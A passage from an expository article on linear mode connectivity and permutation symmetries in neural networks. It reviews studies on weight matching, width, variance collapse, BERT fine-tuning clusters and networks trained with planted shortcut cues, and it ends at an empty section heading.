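(A negative barrier means that the averaged network has a lower loss than the originals.)

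These reductions are small. If the two sets of weights have the same norm and are perpendicular before matching, a 7% reduction in distance raises their cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.13, and a 20% reduction raises it to 0.36.

The predicted barriers come from a Taylor approximation, which estimates the loss midway between two matched networks from the slope and curvature of the loss at each network. The approximation works when the networks are close together. It predicts a severe barrier for VGG11 and ResNet20, where there is almost none, and comes near the measured value only for MNIST. The low barriers therefore can't be explained by the matched networks being nearly the same point in weight space.

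### The dominant directions of a layer

Ito and colleagues' own explanation is that matching aligns only the parts of the weights that matter most. They found these parts with singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix down into separate steps. Each step takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number, and sends it out along another direction. The directions are the *singular vectors* and the numbers are the *singular values*. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. As a formula,

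W = s₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ + s₂·u₂·v₂ᵀ + …,

where v₁ is the first input direction, u₁ the matching output direction, and s₁ the largest singular value. Permuting units changes the directions but not the singular values. The values are hardly a problem anyway, since they were nearly identical in the hidden layers of ten networks trained from different seeds. Separate runs differ mainly in their directions.

Two layers can have the same dominant direction but differ in the other one. Suppose layers A and B both multiply the first coordinate of their input by 4, but A leaves the second coordinate unchanged while B flips its sign. Both layers have singular values 4 and 1. Ignoring the ReLU, they behave as follows.

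| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (20, 0) | (20, 0) | (20, 0) |
| (5, 1) | (20, 1) | (20, −1) | (20, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

Averaging preserves the dominant direction and removes the other. The averaged layer is almost as good as the originals if nearly all inputs look like the first two rows, but it is useless if inputs like the third row are common.

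Real layers have many minor directions, and these account for most of the distance between networks. Suppose a layer has one dominant direction with a singular value of 4 and 100 minor ones with a value of 1. If none of the directions in the two networks overlap, the squared distance between the weights is 2 × (16 + 100) = 232. Aligning the dominant direction perfectly removes 32 and leaves 200. The distance itself falls only about 7%, from 15.2 to 14.1, although the two layers now produce the same output for any input along the dominant direction.

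Weight matching automatically favours the dominant directions. Ito and colleagues proved that minimizing the distance is equivalent to maximizing a sum over all pairs of directions from the two networks. Each pair contributes the product of its two singular values, the overlap of its output directions and the overlap of its input directions. In the example, aligning the two dominant directions adds 4 × 4 = 16 to the sum, while aligning two minor ones adds 1.

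The researchers checked this in trained networks with an alignment score that is 1 if all the directions match and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Matching the networks raised the score from almost zero, and the increase was larger when they counted only directions with singular values above 30% of the largest. In the fully connected networks, the score between the dominant directions of the averaged network and those of the originals was above 0.8. Activation matching gave much the same results.

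The activations that enter a hidden layer also have their largest components along the directions with large singular values, so the aligned directions are the ones the layer uses most. The size of these components may partly reflect something that has little to do with image content. ReLU outputs are never negative, and the measurement did not subtract the average activation, so a pattern present for every image would also count as a large component.

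The explanation is less convincing for the convolutional networks. In VGG11 and ResNet20, the score between two matched networks reached only about 0.2, even for the dominant directions. Ito and colleagues argue that partial alignment still helps the averaged network. This is plausible, but by their measure most of what the layers in these networks do remains unaligned.

They also object to Zhou and colleagues' account of weight matching, because reducing the distance by 7% hardly makes the first factor of the commutativity product small. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute commutativity itself. In the small example, the weights of A and B differ only in how they act on the second coordinate, so the product is exactly zero if the activations entering the two layers differ only in the first coordinate. The two findings are compatible if the weights differ mostly along directions in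 which the activations are small.

This would also help explain why narrow networks are harder to connect. According to Zhou and colleagues, large singular values make up a greater share of the total in narrow networks, so there is more to align, with fewer units to rearrange. Ito and colleagues found that a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduces this share, and both are known to make networks easier to connect by weight matching.

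### A low barrier without aligned directions

If a low barrier required aligned directions, every permutation that produced one would align them. The straight-through estimator can test this because it searches for a permutation with low loss at the midpoint, without using similarity. Ito and colleagues ran a version of it on the same networks.

| Network and dataset | Change in distance | Measured barrier | Alignment of dominant directions |
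|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | almost none | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | almost none | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | −2.9% | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | −8.9% | −0.04 | 0.21 |

The barriers are about as low as with weight matching, but in three of the four settings the dominant directions are close to unrelated. MNIST is a partial exception because its score of 0.21 is as high as the scores for VGG11 and ResNet20 with weight matching.

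These results also affect how much one can infer from the layerwise property. Zhou and colleagues found that it held for fully connected networks aligned with the straight-through estimator, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the estimator leaves the dominant directions mostly unaligned there too, as it did on Fashion-MNIST, then an averaged network can have the layerwise property even though the original networks have few directions in common.

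### Connecting three or more networks

Two permutations that work equally well for a pair of networks may not work equally well when a third network is added. Ito and colleagues took three networks, a, b and c, and aligned b and c with a, but not with each other. If the permutations work by aligning dominant directions, then those directions in b and c should match each other because both match a's. If each permutation only finds a low-loss path to a, there is no reason to expect a low barrier between b and c.

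The experiment supported this reasoning. After weight matching, the dominant directions of b and c were clearly aligned, even though those two networks had not been matched to each other. The barrier between them was lower than with the straight-through estimator, and accuracy was more even across the region around all three networks. A low barrier between networks that were never matched directly is better evidence of something shared than a low barrier between a matched pair, because the search could not have produced it.

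That advantage disappears if the search covers all the networks at once. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, showed that methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into one low-loss region. They then extended the straight-through estimator to several networks. The average of all the networks had nearly the same loss as the originals, and the barriers between all pairs were small. The loss surface around the average became flatter as they added networks. So whether networks that all connect with one another share the same dominant directions depends on how the researchers found the permutations.

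### What do connected networks have in common?

A low barrier is evidence of shared representations only when combined with a measurement of what the permutation aligned. For weight matching and activation matching, the measurements support only the claim that separate runs learn similar dominant directions in each layer. The similarity is close in small fully connected networks and looser in convolutional ones.

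This is possible even though individual units match poorly. A singular vector is a weighted combination of all the units in a layer, and aligning it means pairing each unit with one in the other network that has a similar weight. The paired units may differ in everything else they respond to. If a layer's activity is concentrated in a few such combinations, averaging can preserve most of that activity while blurring what almost every unit responds to.

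Rare features are the least protected when networks are averaged. A detector for something that appears in one photograph in a thousand adds very little to a layer's average activity, so it tends to fall among the minor directions, which matching leaves largely unaligned. If averaging destroyed the detector and the network then misclassified all of those photographs, its error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The loss barrier would therefore look much the same whether two networks shared many such detectors or none. Most of the units that recur across runs of GPT-2 are detectors for rare features.

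## Can two networks connect without having matching units?

Ainsworth and colleagues found that the loss barrier between aligned networks shrinks as the networks get wider. Wider networks may have more similar units, since each unit has more possible partners, in which case low barriers in wide networks would be good evidence of matching units. But width might also make averaging the weights less harmful, whether or not the units match.

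Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, separated these two explanations by measuring the match itself.

### Wider networks connect better but do not match better

Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet20s from separate random seeds, at widths from the standard one up to 32 times that. For each pair, they measured the permutation correlation (the mean correlation of paired units under the best one-to-one pairing), averaged over all layers. A value of 1 means that the two networks' layers are identical apart from the order and scale of their units. As width increased, the barrier after permutation fell, as in earlier work, but the permutation correlation stayed almost constant and far below 1.

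It would have to reach 1 at infinite width, because the randomness of the starting weights averages out and both networks begin with the same mix of units. Networks 32 times the usual width are evidently still far from that limit.

Brown and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they averaged networks without first permuting them to match their units. In the first, they averaged pairs of trained networks. The barrier still fell considerably with width, which better matching can't explain. In the second, they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. The random network had no learned features to share, yet the accuracy that the trained network lost through averaging also shrank with width.

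Their explanation is that wide networks tolerate noise. If a network still works after a random disturbance to its weights, it may also work after its weights are averaged with a second network's, because the second network acts as another disturbance.

Width helps because the same total disturbance shifts a wider layer's output less. Suppose a disturbance of total size d falls on a layer with n inputs and n outputs. Spread over n² weights, it changes each weight by about d/n. A unit in the next layer adds up n of these changes, which have random signs and partly cancel. If |h| is the length of the vector of incoming activations, the unit's total shifts by about (d/n)·|h|, and the whole layer's output shifts by about (d/√n)·|h|. With d fixed, the output of a layer 32 times wider shifts about 5.7 (√32) times less. The trained weights' effect doesn't shrink in this way because training has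 coordinated them.

Brown and colleagues conclude that a low barrier overstates how similar the units of two networks are. They don't claim that similarity plays no part, and it may play one, since permutation still lowers the barrier in their experiments.

### Averaging weakens the signal, and rescaling restores it

The barrier also depends on *variance collapse*, which has nothing to do with features or noise. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found that this collapse occurs in averaged networks, whose units respond less and less to differences between inputs as the signal moves through the layers.

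Let X₁ and X₂ be the values of two paired units over many inputs, with equal variance v and correlation ρ. Their average has the variance

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ¼ · (v + v + 2ρv) = v · (1 + ρ)/2.

Only perfectly correlated units keep all their variance. Jordan and colleagues report a typical correlation of about 0.4 between aligned units, which leaves 70% of the variance. The table also lists two other quantities that follow from the same assumptions.

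| Correlation ρ between paired units | Share of variance left | Factor that restores the original spread | Correlation of the averaged unit with each original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The calculation is exact only in the first layer, where both networks receive the same input, but the loss should compound with depth. If every layer kept 0.7 of the variance, ten layers would leave 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In an averaged fully connected network with 35 layers, the variance fell almost to zero by the last layer. In VGG and ResNet50 networks, it fell more than tenfold. A network can't classify images if its last layers respond almost identically to all of them.

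REPAIR multiplies each unit of the averaged network by one constant and adds another, so that the unit's mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. About 5,000 training examples are enough to estimate the constants. For two aligned ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, this raised the averaged network's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the originals. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from below 1% to 56.5%, and the barrier, measured in classification error, fell from 76 percentage points to 20.

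Rescaling doesn't make the units match better. Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive constant or adding any constant to them doesn't change their correlation with another unit's, so the last column of the table is the same before and after rescaling. The two original networks and the permutation that aligns them also stay the same. Rescaling gives each layer signals of the strength its weights were trained on. For the pair of ResNet50s, the barrier is 76 points before rescaling and 20 after, with the same match.

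Variance collapse also explains why the first successes depended on the kind of normalization. Ainsworth and colleagues had used layer normalization, which rescales the activations for each input and so limits the collapse. Batch normalization, which is more common, uses fixed constants after training. In ResNet20s 8 times the usual width, Jordan and colleagues measured a midpoint accuracy of 90.3% with layer normalization and 32.3% with batch normalization. Rescaling raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%. Someone comparing the barriers before rescaling might have wrongly concluded that only networks with layer normalization learn the same features every time.

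The last row of the table weakens the averaging premise. The average of two uncorrelated units still has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. A later layer that takes many such averages as input could recover much of what either network was computing, provided that the contributions from the other network cancel out.

At ordinary width they don't cancel well enough. Jordan and colleagues also rescaled averages of unaligned networks. This helped when one network made up most of the blend, but near the midpoint the blend needed both alignment and rescaling to work well. So an average correlation of about 0.4 is poor evidence that two units are the same, but it makes a large difference to whether the averaged network works. Jordan and colleagues did not see unaligned networks improve with width because, as Brown and colleagues point out, they had not reset the normalization constants in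 that experiment.

### Wide networks can connect with no permutation

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues found that unaligned networks can have almost no barrier between them. They compared networks aligned by weight matching with unaligned networks, all at 16 times their usual width, or 32 times for ResNet20. The table gives the barriers at the midpoint, with accuracy barriers in percentage points.

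| Network and dataset | Accuracy lost, no permutation | Accuracy lost, weight matching | Loss barrier, no permutation | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The results vary too much from pair to pair to conclude that matching does harm. Matching clearly helps at smaller widths, but in very wide networks random permutations work about as well.

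This holds only under certain conditions. The researchers had to multiply the averaged network's final outputs by a constant, which they fitted on a fifth of the test images. This scaling doesn't change which class has the highest output, but the loss stays high without it. They also reset the normalization constants and trained with a fairly strong weight decay of 0.003. At 0.0001, the averaged VGG-11 and ResNet20 networks had large barriers. When they switched to an optimizer that also uses the curvature of the loss, a clear barrier remained in every case except MNIST. Their hardest dataset was CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, so it is unclear whether the result extends to ImageNet networks of any practical width.

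Their explanation is that the averaged network runs both originals side by side. If the crossed terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations, are zero, the two computations don't interfere. Ito and colleagues call this condition *reciprocal orthogonality*. If the ReLU also leaves them separate, and the layers have no biases, layer ℓ of the blended network computes

f_ℓ(λθa + (1 − λ)θb) = λ^ℓ · f_ℓ(θa) + (1 − λ)^ℓ · f_ℓ(θb).

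At the midpoint of a network with four layers, the output is 1/16 of the sum of the original outputs, or 1/8 of their average. The class with the highest average output still wins, but with much less confidence. If there are two classes and both original networks score the correct one 8 higher than the other, each gives it a probability of 99.97%. The averaged network scores it only 1 higher, which gives a probability of 73%. This is why the outputs need to be multiplied by a constant.

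One network's weights can respond only weakly to the other's activations because, with strong weight decay, wide layers respond to only a few of the directions available to them. Suppose a layer with 2,048 inputs responds to 20 directions, and the other network's activations point in a random direction. On average, only 20/2,048, or about 1%, of their squared length lies in those 20 directions. The researchers measured the crossed terms and found that they shrank relative to the uncrossed ones as width grew, in every layer except the first. Most units were also nearly inactive, and the active units of the two networks overlapped less in wider networks, so the ReLU mostly keeps the two computations separate.

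Weight matching, by contrast, makes the active units overlap, so the crossed terms add up to about the same as the uncrossed ones, which is the commutativity that Zhou and colleagues observed. Ito and colleagues found that without a permutation, commutativity fails in every layer but the first. A low barrier can therefore arise either because two networks are similar enough to combine or because their active units overlap too little to interfere with each other. In the second case, the networks could have entirely different features.

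Ito and colleagues also tested whether noise tolerance alone could explain their results. They moved a trained network in a random direction, as far as the distance to another trained network. This had almost no effect once the networks were modestly wider, but they had to be far wider before averaging two trained networks had as little effect. A second trained network is therefore more disruptive than noise of the same size, presumably because its weights are coordinated too. Noise also would not explain why output strength falls steadily with depth.

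This complicates Brown and colleagues' account, but low barriers still do not show that two networks have matching units. The two groups may also have observed somewhat different effects. Brown and colleagues followed Jordan and colleagues' set-up, which uses a weight decay of 0.0001 for ResNet20. Ito and colleagues' unaligned networks did not connect at that setting.

### Is a random network a fair baseline?

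Brown and colleagues found that two randomly initialized, untrained networks had a higher permutation correlation than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths. They take this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of units, since training seems to make the two networks' units less alike.

But units in two random networks may match because they are simple. In an extreme case, the input is a single number x and the units have no biases, so every ReLU unit computes a multiple of either max(x, 0) or max(−x, 0). If both networks are wide, about half the units in each are of each kind, so nearly all can be paired with a correlation of 1, though neither network has learned anything. Photographs are far more complicated, but a few properties such as overall brightness account for much of the variation among them, and random units tend to reflect those properties.

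*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows a related problem with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between two sets of activations that ignores rotation and overall scale. By CKA, two random ResNets were at least as similar as a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy, because images that are similar as inputs also tend to have similar activations in any network, trained or not. Correcting for this lowered the random pair's score to 0.43, far below the other pair's.

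In the example with a single number, each unit that computes a multiple of max(x, 0) matches every such unit in the other network equally well, so it has no particular counterpart. The mean correlation can therefore be high even when no unit has a distinctive match. This may be why Dravid and colleagues, who counted only pairs of units that were each other's closest match, found far more matches in trained language models than in untrained ones.

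Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of ResNets and VGGs on ImageNet and found that untrained networks scored lower than trained ones on every measure they used, including permutation correlation, so mean correlation doesn't always favour random networks. Width doesn't obviously explain the disagreement between studies, because these networks have many layers as wide as those in a widened ResNet20. The studies also differ in their datasets and architectures. Kapoor and colleagues read only the central pixel of each channel's output, and they fitted and scored their permutations on different images. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

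Kapoor and colleagues also used a fairer baseline than an untrained network. They applied a random rotation to the activations of one trained network and searched for the best permutation again. The rotated layer contains the same information, so any drop in the score must come from the loss of the original units. Across the layers of ResNet18, permutation correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 with the original units and from 0.15 to 0.58 after rotation. The original units scored between 10% and 202% higher, depending on the layer. Individual units therefore agree more than they would if the networks shared only a subspace, but in some layers the difference is slight.

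*Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites such above-chance scores as support for the view that hard tasks force minimal solutions to align. The results from very wide networks do not necessarily contradict this view, since those networks are unlikely to be minimal solutions to CIFAR-10. But Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the eventual alignment appears within the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy levels off, which is harder to reconcile with a strong role for the task. They attribute the alignment mostly to the statistics of the images and the design of the networks.

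A permutation can connect two networks in a useful way even before their units have learned any features. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) trained two fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, found the permutation that aligned them, and applied it to the networks' original random weights. The average of these two untrained networks classified images significantly better than chance, and averaging more of them improved the result further. Some of the information needed to classify images must have come from the permutation, which the researchers chose using the data. A layer in one of these experiments had 2,048 units, and choosing one of its 2,048! orderings is itself a crude form of training. The effect did not appear in convolutional networks.

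The comparison with random networks is therefore weaker evidence against shared features than it first seems. But it does show that a permutation correlation of, say, 0.4 means little on its own, because part of it may come from the images. The size of that part depends on the layer and the width.

### Does a constant correlation rule out a shared subspace?

Two networks can use the same subspace and still have a low permutation correlation, because permutation correlation compares units one at a time. Suppose both networks use exactly the same 50-dimensional subspace, but their units point in random directions within it. If the other network has 64 units, as in the last block of an ordinary ResNet20, a given unit's correlation with its best partner will typically be about 0.32. With 2,048 units, 32 times as many, it will be about 0.46. In a 500-dimensional subspace, the figures are about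 0.10 and 0.15. One-to-one pairing would give somewhat lower values. Permutation correlation could therefore rise only slowly with width even if the networks shared the whole subspace.

Similarity measures that ignore the choice of axes do change with width. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, used canonical correlation analysis to compare groups of five convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. This method finds the weighted sums of units in one network that correlate best with weighted sums in the other. Wider networks were much more similar to one another than narrow ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports the same trend with CKA, which approached 1 as width increased, first in the early layers and then in the later ones.

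Together with Brown and colleagues' flat curve, these findings suggest that as networks get wider, their subspaces become more similar but the units that span them do not. This similarity has limits. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* used CKA and traced it mainly to the directions with the most variance. In the last hidden layer, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Networks that classify the same images correctly have to share roughly that much. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) also found that very wide or deep networks develop blocks of layers whose representations are similar within a network but differ strongly between seeds.

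A shared subspace does not make the units arbitrary either. Brown and colleagues found that randomly rotating a network's layers reduces its accuracy, even when the later layers can retrain. A random set of axes therefore does not work well, although many other sets may.

### What does the barrier add to the correlation?

Permutation correlation measures more directly whether two networks have the same units, and a low barrier adds little further evidence that they do. The barrier measures how much the remaining mismatch affects the output.

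Suppose two pairs of networks both have a mean correlation of 0.4. In the first pair, 40% of the units match perfectly and the rest don't match at all. In the second, every unit has a correlation of 0.4 with its partner. Despite having the same mean correlation, the two pairs might produce averaged networks that behave very differently, especially if the perfectly matched units in the first pair matter most for the output. A low barrier in the first pair would suggest that the mismatched units matter less, or at least that the network can tolerate the mismatch.

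To attribute a low barrier to the match, researchers need to compare it with the barrier for the same two networks, rescaled in the same way but joined by a random permutation. The difference between the two barriers is the alignment's contribution. This contribution was large near the midpoint in the networks of ordinary width that Jordan and colleagues tested, but almost zero in Ito and colleagues' widest networks. Even a large difference shows only that the permutation aligned something useful, which may be a layer's dominant directions rather than its individual units.

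The barriers closest to zero are the weakest evidence of shared units, because they come from very wide networks, where barriers can be low without any alignment. Ordinary networks do need the alignment on ImageNet, but even after rescaling, a barrier of 20 percentage points remained for ResNet50, and 13 for a version twice as wide.

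## Does a loss barrier mean that two networks work differently?

A low barrier is weak evidence that two networks have matching units. Barriers could still be good evidence about mechanisms, in particular about which properties of the input the networks rely on. Two inferences are easy to confuse here:

- If there is a barrier between two networks, they use different mechanisms. This holds only if networks with the same mechanism always connect.
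- If there is no barrier between two networks, they use the same mechanism. This holds only if networks with different mechanisms never connect.

Evidence for one inference is not necessarily evidence for the other, and both have simple counterexamples. Networks A and B in the first table compute the same function in the same way, yet the barrier between them is 9 until their units are in the same order. Two networks can also work differently with no barrier between them. Suppose that two inputs x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, and that one network computes ReLU(x1) while another computes ReLU(x2). Their average computes ReLU((x1 + x2)/2), which gives the right answer on all the training data, so there is no barrier. But for the input (3, 1), the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 1.

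Either inference might still be reliable for networks that come out of ordinary training.

### Fine-tuned language models fall into clusters

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early transformer language model. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained network further on a smaller dataset for one task. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed, which set the order of the data and, for two of the three tasks, the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

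In the first task, MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and in CoLA, whether a sentence is acceptable English. Juneja and colleagues used 100 models each for MNLI and QQP, and 48 for CoLA.

Models that do equally well on such tasks can use different strategies. Diagnostic sets are meant to reveal these differences. HANS contains sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The cat scared the dog", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. PAWS-QQP contains pairs of questions with the same words in a different order, which can change the meaning.

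Juneja and colleagues took the five best and the five worst MNLI models on the word-overlap part of HANS and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI data along the lines between their weights. The best models connected well with each other, and so did the worst, but there were large barriers between the best and the worst.

To compare all the models, they introduced a stricter measure than the loss barrier. The *convexity gap* is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two networks:

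CG(θa, θb) = max over β and γ from 0 to 1 of: B(γθa + (1 − γ)θb, βθa + (1 − β)θb),

where B is the loss barrier. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. It never rises above the loss at the ends, so the loss barrier is 0. But between the second and fourth points it rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and falls again, so the convexity gap is 0.2. The gap picks up two separate dips in which training could settle, and the barrier misses them.

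They then treated the convexity gap as a distance and applied spectral clustering, which groups points that are close together. The MNLI models split into clusters of 88 and 12. The absolute correlation between a model's position relative to the two cluster centres and its accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS was more than 0.65, compared with 0.49 when they used the ordinary barrier.

The table gives each cluster's average scores. A perfect F1 or MCC score is 1, and the last column is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation within the larger cluster.

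| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |
| HANS word overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA, same sources as training, MCC | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.1 |
| CoLA, new sources, MCC | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

The clusters are nearly tied on MNLI, but the larger one is right three times as often on HANS. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller cluster treats a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger one is aware of syntax. The larger cluster tends to do worse on another section of HANS, which has pairs such as "If the dog barked, the cat ran" and "The dog barked". They count this as part of their evidence, reasoning that a model has to recognize a complete clause before it can wrongly assume that the clause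 is true. That explanation doesn't fully fit their description of the smaller cluster, since a model that only compared words would make the same mistake.

The difference between the clusters is also one of degree. The HANS figures cover only pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, so guessing would score 50%. Word overlap misleads even the models in the larger cluster most of the time. Accuracy within that cluster has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so models one standard deviation above and below the average would score about 41% and 19%. That gap is as large as the one between the two clusters' averages, so models in the same cluster can rely on word overlap to quite different degrees.

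### Can a run leave its cluster?

To test whether the models in the weaker cluster only needed more training, Juneja and colleagues clustered the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The researchers concluded that training runs get stuck in the clusters, and that one could predict early on which shortcut a model will end up using.

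Yet Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the clusters along which the MNLI loss stayed almost constant, although HANS performance got worse. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) offers a possible explanation of how runs can still get trapped in one cluster. If the loss surface curves more sharply in the middle of a low-loss path than at its ends, the randomness of training tends to push a network back toward the flatter ends. The evidence for this comes from image classifiers, so the explanation is only tentative for BERT.

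### Do the clusters reflect strategy or quality?

Models that do better on ordinary data usually also do better on unusual data, so the clusters might only separate good models from slightly worse ones. Juneja and colleagues raise this objection and reply that all 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster score at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, but only 1 below it on MNLI. Comparing the two averages gives the opposite ranking, as the table shows. Their better argument is that the smaller cluster scores higher on the clause test, which a difference in overall quality wouldn't explain.

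For QQP the objection is harder to answer. The clusters differ by 7 standard deviations on ordinary data and by 2.4 on PAWS-QQP, and the researchers concede that word order may not be what distinguishes them. They also measured ordinary performance on the same examples as the convexity gaps, which could inflate the link between the two. In CoLA, a single model accounted for every substantial gap. It did better than the others on sentences from new sources, but a pattern can't be established from one model.

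RoBERTa's results make it harder to infer a different mechanism from a barrier. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining. The barriers between its fine-tuned copies were about as large as BERT's, yet the copies didn't form clear clusters and generalized much better on HANS. Those barriers may reflect differences that HANS doesn't test, but nobody could have used them to predict which models rely on word overlap.

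Some of the barriers also depend on how fine-tuning begins. When Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier layer before the rest of BERT, the barriers shrank and the strong clustering disappeared, but performance on HANS changed only slightly. The straight-line distance between the models' weights also predicted HANS performance well, so the barrier may not be the property that matters most.

Juneja and colleagues found that disconnected BERT models usually used different strategies on MNLI, while connected ones usually used similar strategies. These results give some support to both inferences, but they are correlations in models that nobody had trained to use a particular strategy.

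### Networks trained to use a planted shortcut

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, controlled what their networks relied on. They imagine that each image comes from a list of independent properties, such as an object's shape and its background. A network is *invariant* to a property if changing it at random does not raise the loss:

L(θ; original data) = average over α of L(θ; data with the property set to α).

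Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same properties. A network that recognizes cows by their shape is invariant to the background, while one that recognizes them by the grass is not. These two networks are dissimilar even if both label every training image correctly. The definition covers only which properties a network depends on, so two networks that process the same properties with different algorithms count as similar.

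To create networks with known differences, Lubana and colleagues added cues to standard image sets that networks learn readily because the cues are simpler than the objects. Their version of CIFAR-10 had a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, the colour and position of the box together identified the class. A third set, Dominoes, joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing that indicated the image's class. The researchers then tested each network with the cue in place, without it, with a random cue, and with the correct cue on a random image.

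ResNet-18 networks trained with and without the cue behaved very differently on these tests. The straight line between them had a barrier, even after permutation. A curved path did not:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ1 + 2t(1 − t)·θ12 + t²·θ2,

where the researchers trained the middle set of weights, θ12, to keep the loss low along the path. But the networks along this curve behaved differently from one another when the cue or the image changed. A low-loss path can therefore lead from one mechanism to another.

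In a further experiment, networks trained on images with the box cue were fine-tuned on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the original and kept relying on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the cue. A barrier also appeared when every original training image contained the cue, because the network had learned nothing about the objects and had to start almost from scratch.

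### How the study handles unit order

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks cannot be connected by a straight line without a loss barrier, "up to architectural symmetries", they must be mechanistically dissimilar. Without that qualification, a network and a copy with its units shuffled would refute the conjecture. They therefore reordered units by activation matching, using the original images without cues. They argue that other symmetries, such as scaling one layer up and the next down, matter little because ordinary training reaches only a tiny fraction of the solutions those symmetries allow.

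Some barriers that remain after matching have nothing to do with mechanism. Jordan and colleagues trained ResNet18s on ordinary CIFAR-10, with no planted cue to rely on, and the aligned networks still had a large barrier between them before rescaling. Attributing a barrier to the box would therefore require comparing it with the barrier between two networks that both learned with the box, or both without it. Fine-tuning is a better comparison, because the fine-tuned network inherits its unit order from the original and the two stay connected when the learning rate is low.

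### The proof supports the reverse of the conjecture

Lubana and colleagues prove a related result for a simple network, whose output is the average of N hidden units:

f(x) = (1/N) · Σ ReLU(wⱼ·x).

Suppose that two such networks, and every network on the line between them, fit all the training data exactly. Wherever two paired units have values of opposite signs before the ReLU, the averaged unit's response is lower than the average of their responses. These errors all lower the output, so they can't cancel out. The midpoint network can therefore fit the data only if the two networks satisfy Zhou and colleagues' weak additivity, with paired units switching on for the same inputs.

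The rest of the proof concerns how complex a property is. A property is simple if one threshold on its value separates the two classes. It is more complex if the classes alternate several times as the value rises, because a network then needs several thresholds to separate them. According to Lubana and colleagues, networks that rely on properties of different complexity have units that switch on for different shares of the inputs. No permutation can then make the units match, so a barrier must remain.

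This shows that certain differences in mechanism cause a barrier, so two networks with no barrier between them do not differ in those ways. The conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies different mechanisms, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

A small experiment supports the conjecture. Lubana and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden units on data containing a simple and a complicated property. Two networks that had learned the complicated property from different seeds could be connected after permutation, but neither could be connected to a network that had learned the simple one. However, the networks had only one hidden layer, and the data was artificial. The hand-built pair in *Git Re-Basin* is a counterexample to the conjecture if permutation is the only symmetry allowed. Both networks depend on x1 and x2 in the same way, so they are mechanistically similar, yet no permutation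 connects them. But Lubana and colleagues are mainly concerned with networks found by ordinary training, which might rarely produce such pairs.

They also accept that networks with different mechanisms can sometimes connect. The example with x1 and x2 at the start of this section is such a case, because the two properties are equally simple. They reply that a network trained on data with two equally simple cues will learn to use both, so two networks that each use only one should be rare. This is plausible for cues that are equally easy to learn and always present together, but less plausible for cues that are only roughly alike.

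### Making a network change its mechanism

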